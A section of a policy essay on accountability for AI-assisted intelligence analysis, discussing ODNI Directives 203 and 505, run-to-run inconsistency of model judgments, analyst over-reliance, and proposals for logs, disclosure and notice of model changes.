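### Who answers for the judgment

Some people see no need for new rules, because a human analyst signs the product. SCSP found that many practitioners regarded AI as "just another software tool" that existing ways of adopting technology could handle. The directives support this view. Directive 203 applies to products however analysts make them, and under Directive 505 staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI. Hughes and colleagues likewise leave responsibility with the body that produces the assessment. On this view, an analyst who can't explain a changed judgment shouldn't sign the product.

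The colleague in the opening example shows where this falls short. On Tuesday she reads the system's argument for "likely", checks the cited reports, finds both sound, and signs. She has been careful, but she can't tell from one answer that most runs on the same folder produce "unlikely". Signing makes her responsible if the explanation is false, but doesn't give her the information she needs to make sure it is true. A rule that holds her responsible is fair only if the system shows her the other runs and the earlier judgment.

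People also check less carefully when a tool usually works. McMahon cites studies in which some knowledge workers relied on AI so heavily that it replaced their own judgment. Some participants in SCSP's workshops expected AI checks to reduce the need for several layers of management review, which would leave fewer people to catch a mistake. Edmondson writes that the pressures of digital platforms rarely show up as immediate errors, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that signatures are working.

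Analysts will also have to sign for more work done by machines. The CIA has produced its first AI-assisted intelligence report, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects officers to manage mixed teams of people and machines within a decade, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. When a system answers an official directly, nobody signs. The existing rules assign responsibility for a signed product reasonably well, but they don't ensure that the signer knows enough to vouch for it, and they don't cover direct answers.

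McMahon wants to amend Directive 203 "so it's clear who owns the analysis". The amendment would add text to the objectivity standard telling analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon concedes that the existing word "methodologies" could already cover a note on AI's role, but points out that analysts may not know when AI shaped the material they received. Directive 505, issued seven months later, settled much of the question of who owns the analysis. The amendment would still make the duty more visible to analysts, but it would not require them to explain a change of model. McMahon examined only the standards on separating facts from judgments and on alternative hypotheses, because they suited simple tests.

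SCSP also wants Directive 203 to state how far analysts are accountable for what AI does, and expects agencies to divide accountability between humans and machines. Dividing it that way is risky, because it leaves no one to question or discipline for the machine's share. It would be better to divide accountability among people. The analyst could be accountable for the judgment and its explanation, and a named official who runs the system could be accountable for the log, the tests and the notice of model changes.

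The British proposals are the most detailed on what to tell readers, but one of them would work against the change standard. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts combine a model's accuracy and its historic consistency into a single rating of statistical confidence. A system that is usually right but varies between runs could then get the same rating as one that is consistent but often wrong. Someone trying to explain a changed judgment needs to know which kind of system produced it, so the annex should report the two figures separately. The four tests of stability and change would fit naturally into the same study's proposal to accredit AI systems before analysts use them.

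Other articles in the CIA's journal address the analyst's role more broadly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that without new investments and policies the agencies could become obsolete before they know it. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) says analysts' work centers on tasks such as weighing competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. Deciding whether a new model's reading of the spring exercises is better than the old one requires this kind of work. Pfaff also notes that a language model, if asked, will deny that it can create new knowledge. That denial is less useful than the list of tasks, because models' accounts of themselves are poor evidence of what they can do.

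There is still no settled way to measure compliance. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by the Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that a model meets Directive 203. It notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way. It lists objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, but not the explanation of changed judgments. The tests in the table would answer part of the research question, but agencies would first have to find out whether reviewers agree on what counts as an adequate explanation.

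Most of these requirements don't need a new directive. ODNI lets agencies write supplemental standards for their own missions, and its deputy director for mission integration issues the criteria reviewers use to rate products. In December 2024 ODNI also issued a separate, detailed standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. A similar document could specify the log, the disclosure of runs and the notice of model changes. Directive 203 itself seems to need amending only to extend "previously published analysis" to answers that officials receive directly, and to state that a new model does not in itself count as different reasoning.

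ODNI has opportunities to do this. In March 2026 it was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), although the announcement dealt mainly with cybersecurity. That June the president directed ODNI and the FBI in a memo to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies could use those relationships to ask for advance warning of model changes and for continued access to old versions, which they would need to compare an old model with its replacement.
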